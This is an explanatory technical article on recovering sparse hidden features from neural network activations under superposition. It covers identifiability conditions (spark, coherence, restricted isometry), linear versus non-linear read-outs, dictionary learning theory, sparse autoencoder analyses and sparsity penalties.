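# Recovering sparse hidden factors from neural network activations when there are more factors than dimensions

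## The problem: more hidden factors than measured dimensions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units, called the layer's activation vector for that input. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the main stream of information between layers carries 512 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). In the larger Pythia-410M, it carries 1,024. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, would like to translate these numbers into statements about the input, such as "this text is a question" or "this text mentions a tennis player". Most of the numbers are hard to translate individually, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that units with one clear meaning seem rare in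 large language models. Sparse recovery instead treats the activation vector as a sum of contributions from a much longer list of hidden factors. It assumes that only a few of these factors are active for any one input, and aims to identify them.

### Activations, factors and the equation between them

A hidden factor is a quantity that helps generate the activation but that nobody measures directly. Interpretability papers usually call it a feature or a concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as any function that gives each text a number, for example 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if not. Such a factor depends only on the text and exists whether or not any network represents it. Elhage and colleagues wanted a narrower definition, because "cat plus car" is also a function of the input but looks like a mixture of two factors,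 "cat" and "car", rather than a factor itself. They considered "properties that humans can understand", but a network might well use a property that no human has thought of yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a whole unit, which they admit is slightly circular. The algebra is the same under any of these definitions, but the meaning of "the true factors" depends on which one is used.

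The model assigns each factor a direction in activation space, called an atom: a column of d numbers, where d is the number of dimensions in the activation. The activation y is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by the strength of its factor:

y = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m, or for short y = Wz.

The dictionary is the matrix W, whose columns are the m atoms. The code is the list of strengths z, and k is the number of its non-zero entries. Atoms have length one by convention, because otherwise one could double an atom and halve its strengths without changing their product. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. A good code for it would have non-zero entries for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory, and zeros nearly everywhere else.

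When m is larger than d, the equation y = Wz is a system of d equations in m unknowns, so some non-zero codes n satisfy Wn = 0 because their contributions to the activation cancel. Adding any multiple of such an n to a code that fits y gives another code that fits equally well. The codes that satisfy Wn = 0 form a space of at least m − d dimensions. With 512 measured dimensions and 2,048 atoms, there are at least 1,536 independent ways to change the code without changing the activation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare this to a three-dimensional object and its flat shadow, which many other objects could have cast.

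### A three-atom example

Two dimensions and three atoms are enough to see all of this. Let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the activation is (1.2, 1.6). One way to build it is 1.2 times the first atom plus 1.6 times the second, which is the code (1.2, 1.6, 0). Another is twice the third atom, the code (0, 0, 2). The invisible code here is (0.6, 0.8, −1), so the full set of solutions is

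z = (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t), for any number t.

| t | Code | Active factors | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | (−1.8, −2.4, 5) | 3 | 34 |

Requiring the strengths to be nonnegative helps little, since it still allows every t from 0 to 2. Taking the solution with the smallest sum of squares, the usual textbook remedy for a system with too many unknowns, does not help either, because it gives t = 1, where all three factors are active. Only the solution at t = 2 has a single active factor, so a preference for sparse codes selects it.

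Whether the sparse code (0, 0, 2) is correct depends on how the activation was produced. It is correct if factors only ever occur one at a time, but wrong if the input contained the first two factors at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Sparsity is therefore an extra assumption about how factors occur, and it has to be strong enough for the dictionary. If two factors can be active in this example, the ambiguity returns, because the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0, 1.25) both produce the activation (1, 1). Mathematicians have worked out conditions on W and k under which only one sufficiently sparse code can fit an activation.

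### Two meanings of "observations"

People often describe this situation as having more factors than observations, but the word "observations" causes confusion. Here an observation is one measured dimension of a single activation vector, so each vector has d observations. Writers on compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few readings, call them measurements. For example, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses 16 factors, 8 measurements and 3 active factors at a time in most of its synthetic tests.

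In sparse regression, an observation is a sample. For example, a statistician might have a health outcome for each of 100 patients and want to predict it from the activity of 5,000 genes. The matrix has a row for each patient and a column for each gene, so "fewer observations than variables" means fewer patients than genes. In both problems, a short known vector equals a wide matrix times a long, sparse, unknown vector, so results about when the sparse vector is unique apply to both.

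The statistician, however, already has the matrix and wants one set of coefficients for all patients, so recruiting more patients adds equations. In a network, every input has its own code and the architecture fixes d, so reading more text adds no equations for any particular token's code. For one set of experiments on Pythia-410M in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) collected about 7 million activation vectors. Each vector supplies only 1,024 equations for its own code, but together they provide information about W, which they all share.

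### Finding the codes, and finding the dictionary too

Sparse inference means finding the code behind each activation when the dictionary is known, as in the three-atom example. Dictionary learning is harder because the atoms are also unknown, and we must find one dictionary that gives sparse codes to the whole collection of activations. Studying a real network requires dictionary learning, because training a network does not produce a list of its atoms.

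Recovering the factors is harder when the dictionary is also unknown, because many combinations of dictionary and codes produce the same activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that for a dictionary W, a code z and any invertible m-by-m matrix M, Wz equals (WM)(M⁻¹z), so the dictionary WM with the code M⁻¹z gives exactly the same activation. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, since M⁻¹z usually has many more non-zero entries than z. For example, if three factors in a plane occur strictly one at a time, a plot of many activations shows three straight lines through the origin, and the directions of those lines are the atoms. If the factors occur in pairs, the points spread across the plane and the lines are much harder to make out.

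Testing dictionary learning separately from code inference helps to locate failures. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the true dictionary to a classical algorithm that solves for each code from scratch, and recovery was near-perfect at every scale they tried. They also examined dictionaries from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a dictionary together with an encoder that predicts the code in a single pass. Many atoms in these dictionaries pointed in substantially wrong directions, and running the classical algorithm on the same dictionaries did not bring recovery up to the level reached with the true one.

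### Why a network would have more factors than dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more factors than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is useful for a language model because text refers to an enormous number of things that rarely come up, such as people with a modest public presence, who may appear less than once in a million tokens. A dimension reserved for each would be unused almost all the time. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

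Factors interfere with each other when there are more of them than dimensions. If only the third factor in the three-atom example is active, at strength 2, projecting the activation onto each atom gives readings of 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the first two factors seem to be active when they are not. These false readings are smaller when the atoms overlap less, and they seldom add up when few factors are active at once. A non-linear step can then filter out much of the remaining interference.

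Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic factors of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a final step (a ReLU) that sets negative outputs to zero. When every factor was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each factor was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more factors than they had dimensions.

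That shows superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much carries over to real networks, where the evidence is more circumstantial. Superposition would produce units that respond to unrelated things, but a network with no more factors than dimensions would also have such units if its factors were not aligned with individual units.

### The linear representation hypothesis

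Writing y = Wz assumes that activations are, at least approximately, linear mixtures of factors. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The factors themselves can be complicated functions of the input. For example, whether a text is sarcastic may depend on its words in a very complicated way, but under the hypothesis the network records the result by adding a fixed direction, scaled by the factor's strength. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding suitable directions to its activations. And since most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, the next layer can easily use information stored in a linear format.

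The hypothesis remains an assumption. If the atoms span the space, every activation equals Wz for some z, so the equation alone can't be false. The hypothesis is a substantive claim only if it also requires one fixed dictionary to give sparse codes for all inputs. Peng and colleagues therefore state it as a postulate with a cap on the number of active factors, and they list reasons to doubt it: SAEs that differ only in their random initialization learn different factors, and broad factors in small SAEs can split into narrower ones in larger SAEs. Their own tests were more encouraging. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents (the units of an SAE's code) on two models that turn texts into vectors, and about 70% of the factors in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size. The hypothesis predicts this kind of stability, but SAEs that share data and a training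 method might also share errors.

Other evidence goes against the idea of one direction per factor. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the days of the week form a cycle and colours lie on a curved surface in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. When they moved activations between points on these shapes, the model's outputs changed smoothly, so the shapes seem to matter to the computation. Several atoms together can reproduce a circle, but then no single atom stands for "day of the week".

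The claim that factors can be read out linearly is stronger than the hypothesis that they mix linearly, though the two are often assumed together. Garg and colleagues separate them. With a non-linear method, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active factors out of m grows like k log(m/k). With linear read-outs and a bounded error, it grows at least like (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million factors with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the two requirements at about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical language model layer with 4,096 dimensions falls between them. Both figures leave out the constants in the formulas, so they indicate a rough scale at best, but they show why a linear probe could fail to find a factor that is present in an activation.

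### From image patches to language models

The approach is much older than the networks it is now applied to. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled patches of nature photographs as sums of learned basis functions, with a penalty on codes that spread their activity across many functions. The learned functions were small oriented patterns much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. They used 192 functions for patches of 256 pixels, but their algorithm allowed for more functions than dimensions, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) focused on that case. Around 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved the central theorems of compressed sensing, which guarantee exact recovery of sparse codes from few measurements when the dictionary is suitable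 and known. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues described the search for a network's factors as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, and later that year a team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried the simplest tool available. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reported that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the code's absolute values) recovered the true factors of synthetic data with twice as many factors as dimensions, which slightly surprised the team. On a small language model the results looked too different from the synthetic ones to trust, and one of the researchers later called them underwhelming and suspected too little training. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method further, as did Cunningham and colleagues, who worked on the Pythia models. In the second group's tests, SAE latents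 scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than single units or principal components did, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly vanished by the last.

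## When the true factors can be recovered in principle

Suppose for now that the dictionary W is known and only the code is unknown. In the three-atom example, the activation was enough to identify the active factor if only one factor could be active at a time, but not if two could be active together. This limit depends on the smallest number of atoms that can cancel, meaning that they sum to zero when given suitable nonzero weights. For any dictionary, that number determines how many factors can be active together if the activation is always to identify the code.

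### Spark: when only one sparse code fits

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. In the three-atom example, no two atoms lie on the same line, but 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second equals the third, so the spark is 3.

If the spark is greater than 2k, at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries can fit a given activation. Suppose two different codes of this kind, z and z′, both fit. Then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some group of 2k or fewer atoms cancels, which contradicts the assumption about the spark. The converse also holds. If 2k or fewer atoms cancel, splitting the terms between the two sides of the equation, with at most k on each side, gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.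 This is why the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0, 1.25) gave the same activation in the earlier example.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2. Atoms drawn at random have a spark of d + 1 with probability one. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could then have unique codes for up to 2,048 active factors, however many atoms there are.

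This uniqueness guarantee has limited practical use. The argument assumes an exact fit, and with any noise, a group of atoms that almost cancels is nearly as bad as one that cancels exactly. It also gives no way to find the unique code except by trying combinations of atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the spark is usually intractable to compute. Even for k = 2 and a million atoms, a brute-force check would have to test about 4 × 10²² groups of four.

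### Coherence: a cheap but pessimistic test

Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. One can compute it by checking every pair. A million atoms form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which a modern graphics processor can check in minutes when the atoms have 4,096 dimensions.

The coherence guarantee is that a k-sparse code is unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

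This follows from the spark. The inner products of any s atoms form an s-by-s matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere. If (s − 1)μ is below 1, each diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is invertible and the atoms are linearly independent. Any linearly dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, and if 2k is smaller than that, the spark exceeds 2k. Under the same condition, L1 minimisation, which chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that fit, finds the sparse code without searching through combinations of atoms.

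In the three-atom example, μ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, which covers one active factor. L1 minimisation picks the right code, (0, 0, 2), because its absolute values sum to 2, while those of (1.2, 1.6, 0) sum to 2.8.

### The restricted isometry property

Coherence looks only at the worst pair of atoms and assumes that all the overlaps in a group could be that bad and add up. The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole groups. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ, if every code h with at most s non-zero entries satisfies

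(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In words, W hardly changes the length of a sparse code. The relevant order is 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse codes can have 2k non-zero entries. Any δ below 1 at that order keeps different codes apart. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that a δ below √2 − 1, about 0.414, is enough for L1 minimisation to recover every k-sparse code exactly, and that with noise the error stays in proportion to the noise. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, takes this result as the benchmark for non-linear decoding.

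Verifying that a large dictionary has the property is infeasible. For k = 100 and a million atoms, the number of groups of 200 atoms has more than 800 digits. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every dictionary. Showing that a dictionary fails Candès's condition can be easy, because δ for a single pair of atoms equals their absolute inner product, and one pair with a value above 0.414 violates the condition for every k.

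The property is useful because dictionaries whose atoms point in random directions have it with high probability, and a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(m/k) is enough. But training does not draw a network's atoms at random, so this guarantee does not cover them.

### The numbers for 4,096 dimensions and a million factors

Atoms cannot all be nearly at right angles when there are many more of them than dimensions. The Welch bound makes this precise:

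μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is 0.0156. The coherence guarantee then requires k < 32.6, so this worst-case guarantee covers at most 32 active factors, even for the best possible dictionary. A random dictionary's typical overlap is also about 0.0156 (1/64), but the largest of its 5 × 10¹¹ overlaps will be around 0.11, so the guarantee holds only up to about k = 5.

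The random-dictionary estimate allows far more active factors. For k = 100, k ln(m/k) gives the 920 dimensions quoted earlier, before multiplying by a constant that is about 2 in simulations. With a constant of 1, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for a k of about 545. So for the same random dictionary, the guarantee that holds with high probability but can't be checked covers perhaps a few hundred active factors, compared with about 5 for the checkable guarantee.

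### Reading factors out with a linear map

L1 minimisation is non-linear, because which atoms it uses depends on the activation. A linear read-out is simpler. It takes the inner product of the activation with one fixed vector per factor, and the obvious choice is the factor's own atom. If all k active factors have strength 1, the reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for an active factor and at most kμ for an inactive one. A threshold is guaranteed to separate them when kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges to k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same condition as in the coherence guarantee. For factors of equal strength, the coherence guarantee therefore only covers cases that a simple threshold could handle anyway, which helps to explain why it is so pessimistic for L1.

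Garg and colleagues allow any read-out vectors, not just the atoms, and require an error below some ε on every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1. They show that it is enough for the number of dimensions to grow like k² log m. Their construction uses random atoms with overlaps below ε/k, so that k interfering factors together contribute less than ε. However, the constant factor is large enough that with ε = 0.5, k = 100 and a million factors, the construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each factor its own dimension.

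Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound on d using the matrix of inner products between all m read-out vectors and all m atoms. This matrix must be close to the identity, yet its rank is at most d. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large group of factors and count the large off-diagonal entries. They show that if d is too small, at least 2k factors each disturb the same other factor's read-out by more than ε/k. At least k of those disturbances have the same sign, so an input with those k factors active shifts the read-out by more than ε. This gives the growth rate quoted earlier, (k²/log k) log(m/k).

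Barin-Pacela and colleagues obtained their figure of 20,000 dimensions by putting k = 100 and m = 1,000,000 into this formula with a constant of 1. But the theorem requires ε to exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 in this case. That makes its guarantee uninformative here, since a read-out that always returned zero would never be off by more than 1. Garg and colleagues call the restriction not very consequential because they have much smaller k in mind, on the order of log m. They also state a version for factors that are simply on or off, whose condition this case meets, but its proof relies on the same lemma and seems to need a similar restriction. The quadratic growth is therefore well supported for small k, but the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation.

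Two other results from Garg and colleagues bear on SAEs. First, adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU to a linear read-out does not improve the growth rate. This applies to the encoder of a ReLU SAE, which consists only of a linear read-out, a bias and a ReLU. Second, linear read-outs can work even when all atoms in a dictionary point in almost the same direction. In the dictionaries they construct, each atom is the sum of a distinctive part and a large shared part, and the read-out vectors are nearly orthogonal to the shared part. The coherence of such a dictionary is close to 1, so the coherence guarantee does not cover two or more active factors, even though recovery is easy.

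#### Typical inputs instead of the worst case

A guarantee for every possible combination of factors may ask for too much, since a network mostly meets ordinary inputs. Vompa fixes one set of active factors, draws the atoms at random and asks how often the read-outs go wrong. The interfering terms then have random signs and partly cancel. Without noise, it is sufficient that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p),

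where p is the acceptable chance of an error above ε for any factor. This grows in proportion to k, not k². Vompa compared a slightly sharper version of the estimate with simulations, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings with up to 4,096 factors in up to 512 dimensions, and the two agreed closely where failures were rare.

The growth rate is better, but the constant is large. With ε = 0.5 and p = 1%, recovering 100 active factors out of a million takes about 15,300 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active factors. So even on typical inputs, linear decoding needs many more dimensions than the non-linear estimate.

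An individual read-out can still look quite good. With 100 factors active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, interference adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to each reading. A threshold of 0.5 catches nearly all the active factors and raises a false alarm for only about 0.07% of the inactive ones. But there are almost a million inactive factors, so the 100 correct detections come with roughly 690 false alarms. The same threshold would miss most factors active at strength 0.3. A researcher who trains a probe for one factor and tests it on a balanced set of examples would see neither problem.

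*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a stricter average-case criterion, under which a factor is in linear superposition if a linear decoder explains nearly all of its variance. If factors are uncorrelated and equally variable, the share of variance explained averages at most d/m, which is 0.4% here. Correlations between factors can raise this share.

| Criterion, for d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 | Largest k | What it covers |
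|---|---|---|
| Spark, random dictionary | 2,048 | Uniqueness only, no noise |
| k ln(m/k), constant of 1 | about 545 | L1 minimisation, random dictionary |
| Coherence at the Welch bound | 32 | Every code, best conceivable dictionary |
| Linear read-outs with a threshold | 26 | Typical inputs, equal strengths |
| Coherence, random dictionary | about 5 | Every code |

We don't know whether networks store factors too densely for linear read-outs to recover. They may not, because the next layer's arithmetic is linear. But Vompa points out that transformers can provably decode iteratively and non-linearly over several layers, so they could in principle use factors that no single linear step can recover.

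### When the dictionary is unknown too

Everything so far assumes that W is known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. When the dictionary has to be learned, it can be recovered at best up to the order and scale of its atoms, because the activations determine neither.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that the spark condition is also enough here if there are enough samples from every possible set of k active factors. Suppose that the spark exceeds 2k, every code has at most k non-zero entries, and there is no noise. Then any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces all the activations with k-sparse codes must be the true one, up to order and scale. The result does not require assuming that this dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

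The proof uses the fact that all activations produced by one set of k factors lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by their atoms. If a set produces enough samples, any other dictionary that fits the data must represent at least k of them with a single set of its atoms, so the two subspaces must coincide. Once all the subspaces match, the atoms match too, because each atom spans a line where subspaces intersect. With k = 2, for example, the plane spanned by the tennis and England atoms meets the plane spanned by the tennis and dogs atoms only along the tennis line.

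The theorem guarantees recovery from a number of samples that quickly becomes impractical. Drawing k + 1 random codes from each set of k active factors is enough with probability one, and there are "m choose k" such sets. For the small synthetic problem mentioned earlier, with 16 factors and 3 active, that makes 2,240 samples. With a million factors, it makes 1.5 × 10¹² samples if 2 are active and about 10⁴⁴⁴ if 100 are active. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues had about 7 million activations. The theorem's sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery from realistic amounts of text may still be possible, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

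Hillar and Sommer also give an example of successful recovery. Researchers compressed image patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. The dictionary's atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the oriented patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they judge a latent by the texts that activate it rather than by its atom.

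#### Fewer samples, but a square dictionary

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) show in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that such enormous samples are unnecessary if m = d. If the dictionary is invertible and each entry of the codes is non-zero independently with the same small probability, a number of samples proportional to d log d determines the dictionary and the codes, up to order and scale. For d = 4,096, that is about 34,000 samples before multiplying by the constant. The number can't be much smaller, because every factor has to appear in at least one sample.

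Their idea is to follow one factor across all samples instead of all factors within one sample. A mixture of two factors is non-zero on every sample where either is active, so the sparsest sequences that can be formed by combining the measured dimensions are the factors themselves. Spielman and colleagues turn this into a polynomial-time algorithm that provably succeeds when each code has at most about √d non-zero entries (64 for d = 4,096). The proof requires on the order of d² log² d samples, or about a billion for the same d.

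None of this carries over directly to superposition. The algorithm looks for weighted sums of the measured dimensions that each equal a single factor, but when m exceeds d, at least one factor has no such sum.

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, study a setting closer to that of a neural network, allowing overcomplete dictionaries, noise and outliers. They analyse the objective that practitioners minimise, which is reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Under a random model of sparse codes, and with atoms that are not too coherent, they prove that this objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability. An optimiser that starts close enough can therefore converge to a good solution. But this local result doesn't rule out other minima far from the true dictionary, and an SAE that starts from random weights could end up in one of them.

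### Independence in place of sparsity

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. The overcomplete version allows more factors than measured dimensions. Classical theory shows that, with unlimited data, the dictionary is identifiable up to order and scale even if the factors aren't sparse, as long as no factor has a Gaussian distribution and no two atoms lie on the same line.

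The covariances of the measured dimensions form a d-by-d matrix, which is a weighted sum of one simple term per atom, but many different sets of atoms produce the same matrix. Fourth-order statistics, which involve four dimensions at a time, provide more information. These also split into one term per atom when the factors are independent, but there are about d⁴/24 of them, and under suitable conditions only one set of atoms fits them all, even if m is larger than d. The weight of each atom is the factor's fourth cumulant, which measures how much more often the factor takes extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance. A Gaussian factor has a fourth cumulant of zero, so its atom does not affect these statistics. A factor that is off 99% of the time and otherwise has strength 1 has a standardised fourth cumulant of about 95, so sparse factors suit this method well, although it does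 not require them.

Assuming the factors are independent removes the need for separate samples from every set of active factors, but it has two drawbacks. First, even when the dictionary is known, infinitely many codes fit each activation, so recovering the codes requires sparsity or some other assumption about their distribution. Second, the factors in text are plainly not independent. For example, a headline that mentions Djokovic is much more likely than others to mention Wimbledon.

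### When a sparse autoencoder finds the factors

The theorems about unique dictionaries describe what the data determine, not what a particular network will learn from them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE that has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. The factors are independent, non-negative and zero with probability S. Their recovery theorem has three conditions:

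- S approaches 1, so that practically every input with any active factor has exactly one.
- No two atoms have a positive inner product.
- The SAE has at least as many latents as there are factors.

The true dictionary then minimises the reconstruction error, and the SAE's codes equal the true ones, apart from their order and some unused latents. This works because, when one factor is active, every other read-out is zero or negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Cui and colleagues also claim that no other solution exists when there are as many latents as factors, but their proof works through only the case of two atoms at right angles and then asserts the general case.

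The second condition is very restrictive. In d dimensions, at most 2d non-zero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, so 4,096 dimensions allow at most 8,192 such atoms, not a million. Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with 200 factors in 20 dimensions, can't satisfy the condition unless at least 160 of the factors have no atom. An earlier paper, *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), doesn't need the condition. It adds a bias that subtracts the average activation, and for independent, non-negative, sparse factors it shows approximate recovery that improves as the atoms become less coherent and the factors sparser. However, its bound for on/off factors depends on the sum of an atom's squared overlaps with all the others. With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that sum averages at least 243,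 which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

When several factors are active, Cui and colleagues find that the SAE underestimates some and loses others. In one of their examples, three atoms lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). They attribute this to the SAE, but it causes only part of the loss. The three atoms add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength gives the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which produces exactly the same activation with fewer active factors. Any method that favors sparse codes would return this code instead of the true one. The one-pass encoder is responsible only for the further change from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0), which no longer reproduces the activation.

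#### The reweighted loss

An SAE minimises the error in the activation, whereas the researcher cares about the error in the code. Let e be the difference between the true and the recovered code. When the SAE has the true dictionary, Cui and colleagues show that the two squared errors differ by

eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e,

where I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between atoms, so interference is what lets a good reconstruction coexist with a wrong code. Their remedy is to multiply the reconstruction error in each activation dimension by a weight, with smaller weights for dimensions in which many factors mix. This replaces WᵀW by WᵀΓ²W, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. Since the true mixing is unknown, they use the variance of a dimension as a rough sign of how few factors share it.

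On synthetic data, the reweighted SAE came closer to the true codes when the factors were not very sparse, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as the SAE without reweighting. On Pythia-160M, a language model, its latents scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average on an automated interpretability test, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points across the twelve layers. The test measures whether a language model can predict from a short description when a latent will be active, so higher scores are not evidence that the latents match the network's own factors. No choice of weights can make WᵀΓ²W equal the identity matrix, because WᵀΓ²W has rank at most d, while the identity has rank m, and m > d.

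### What one can check on a language model

Nearly all of these conditions depend on the true dictionary and the true codes, which the researcher is trying to find. The numbers m and k are also unknown. An SAE's number of latents and number of active latents per input are not reliable estimates of m and k, because both largely reflect the researcher's settings. The researcher can compute the conditions for a learned dictionary, but the reliability of the result depends on how well that dictionary matches the true one.

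The coherence condition is the easiest to check, but a language model's factors probably won't satisfy it. Vompa cites evidence that factors which occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. One pair of atoms with an inner product of a third or more reduces the coherence guarantee to a single active factor, and one above 0.414 violates Candès's condition. Recovery may still be possible in both cases, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, overlap between the "Christmas" and "December" directions may not affect recovery on a text about tennis, where neither factor is likely to be active.

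A more informative check is to simulate activations from the learned dictionary. One can make up sparse codes with realistic strengths and combinations, compute the activations they would produce, and see whether L1 minimisation recovers the codes. This measures typical performance on that dictionary directly, without needing the spark or the RIP. It tests only the recovery of codes and assumes that the learned atoms are correct.

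Researchers can test whether factors are independent wherever they have labelled texts, and factors for related topics are not. They can partly test the variety of active sets by counting which latents occur together, but no corpus contains every combination, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires all of them. Exact sparsity without noise is harder to judge because SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and that remainder could be noise, factors that the SAE missed or activity that is not sparse. The uniqueness theorems of Hillar and Sommer and of Spielman and colleagues both assume a perfect fit, so they do not apply to a trained SAE with a reconstruction error, however interpretable its latents are.

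## Choosing a sparsity penalty: L1 and its non-convex alternatives

Since a dictionary rarely fits real activations exactly, researchers trade fit against sparsity and choose the code that minimises

½‖y − Wz‖² + ρ(z₁) + ρ(z₂) + … + ρ(z_m).

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and the penalty ρ for each entry of the code depends on the entry's size. L0 counts the non-zero entries, so it measures sparsity directly, but finding the minimum requires a search through combinations of atoms. The L1 penalty is proportional to each entry's size. This makes the whole objective convex, so every local minimum is a global one and an algorithm can start anywhere. The non-convex penalties lie between these two, rising steeply near zero, like L0, and flattening for large entries.

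### Formulas and thresholding rules

Suppose there is a single unit-length atom, and let x be the inner product of the activation with that atom. The best code is the value of z that minimises ½(x − z)² + ρ(z), where ρ is the penalty. The function that maps x to this value is the penalty's thresholding rule. When all atoms are orthogonal, the same rule applies to each entry of the code separately. Many algorithms for non-orthogonal atoms also use it as a step.

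All the penalties below depend on the size of an entry, t = |x|, and not on its sign, so the table covers only x ≥ 0. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and p, ε, a, γ and s set its shape.

| Penalty | Cost ρ(t) | Derivative for t > 0 | Thresholding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | λ²/2 for any t > 0 | 0 | 0 up to λ, then x ("hard") |
| L1 | λt | λ | 0 up to λ, then x − λ ("soft") |
| Lp, 0 < p < 1 | λtᵖ | λp·tᵖ⁻¹ | 0 up to a threshold, then the larger root t of t + λp·tᵖ⁻¹ = x |
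| Log-sum, ε > 0 | λ ln(1 + t/ε) | λ/(t + ε) | 0 up to a threshold, then ½(x − ε + √((x + ε)² − 4λ)) |
| SCAD, a > 2 | λt up to λ; (2aλt − t² − λ²)/(2(a − 1)) up to aλ; then (a + 1)λ²/2 | λ up to λ; (aλ − t)/(a − 1) up to aλ; then 0 | soft up to 2λ; ((a − 1)x − aλ)/(a − 2) up to aλ; then x |
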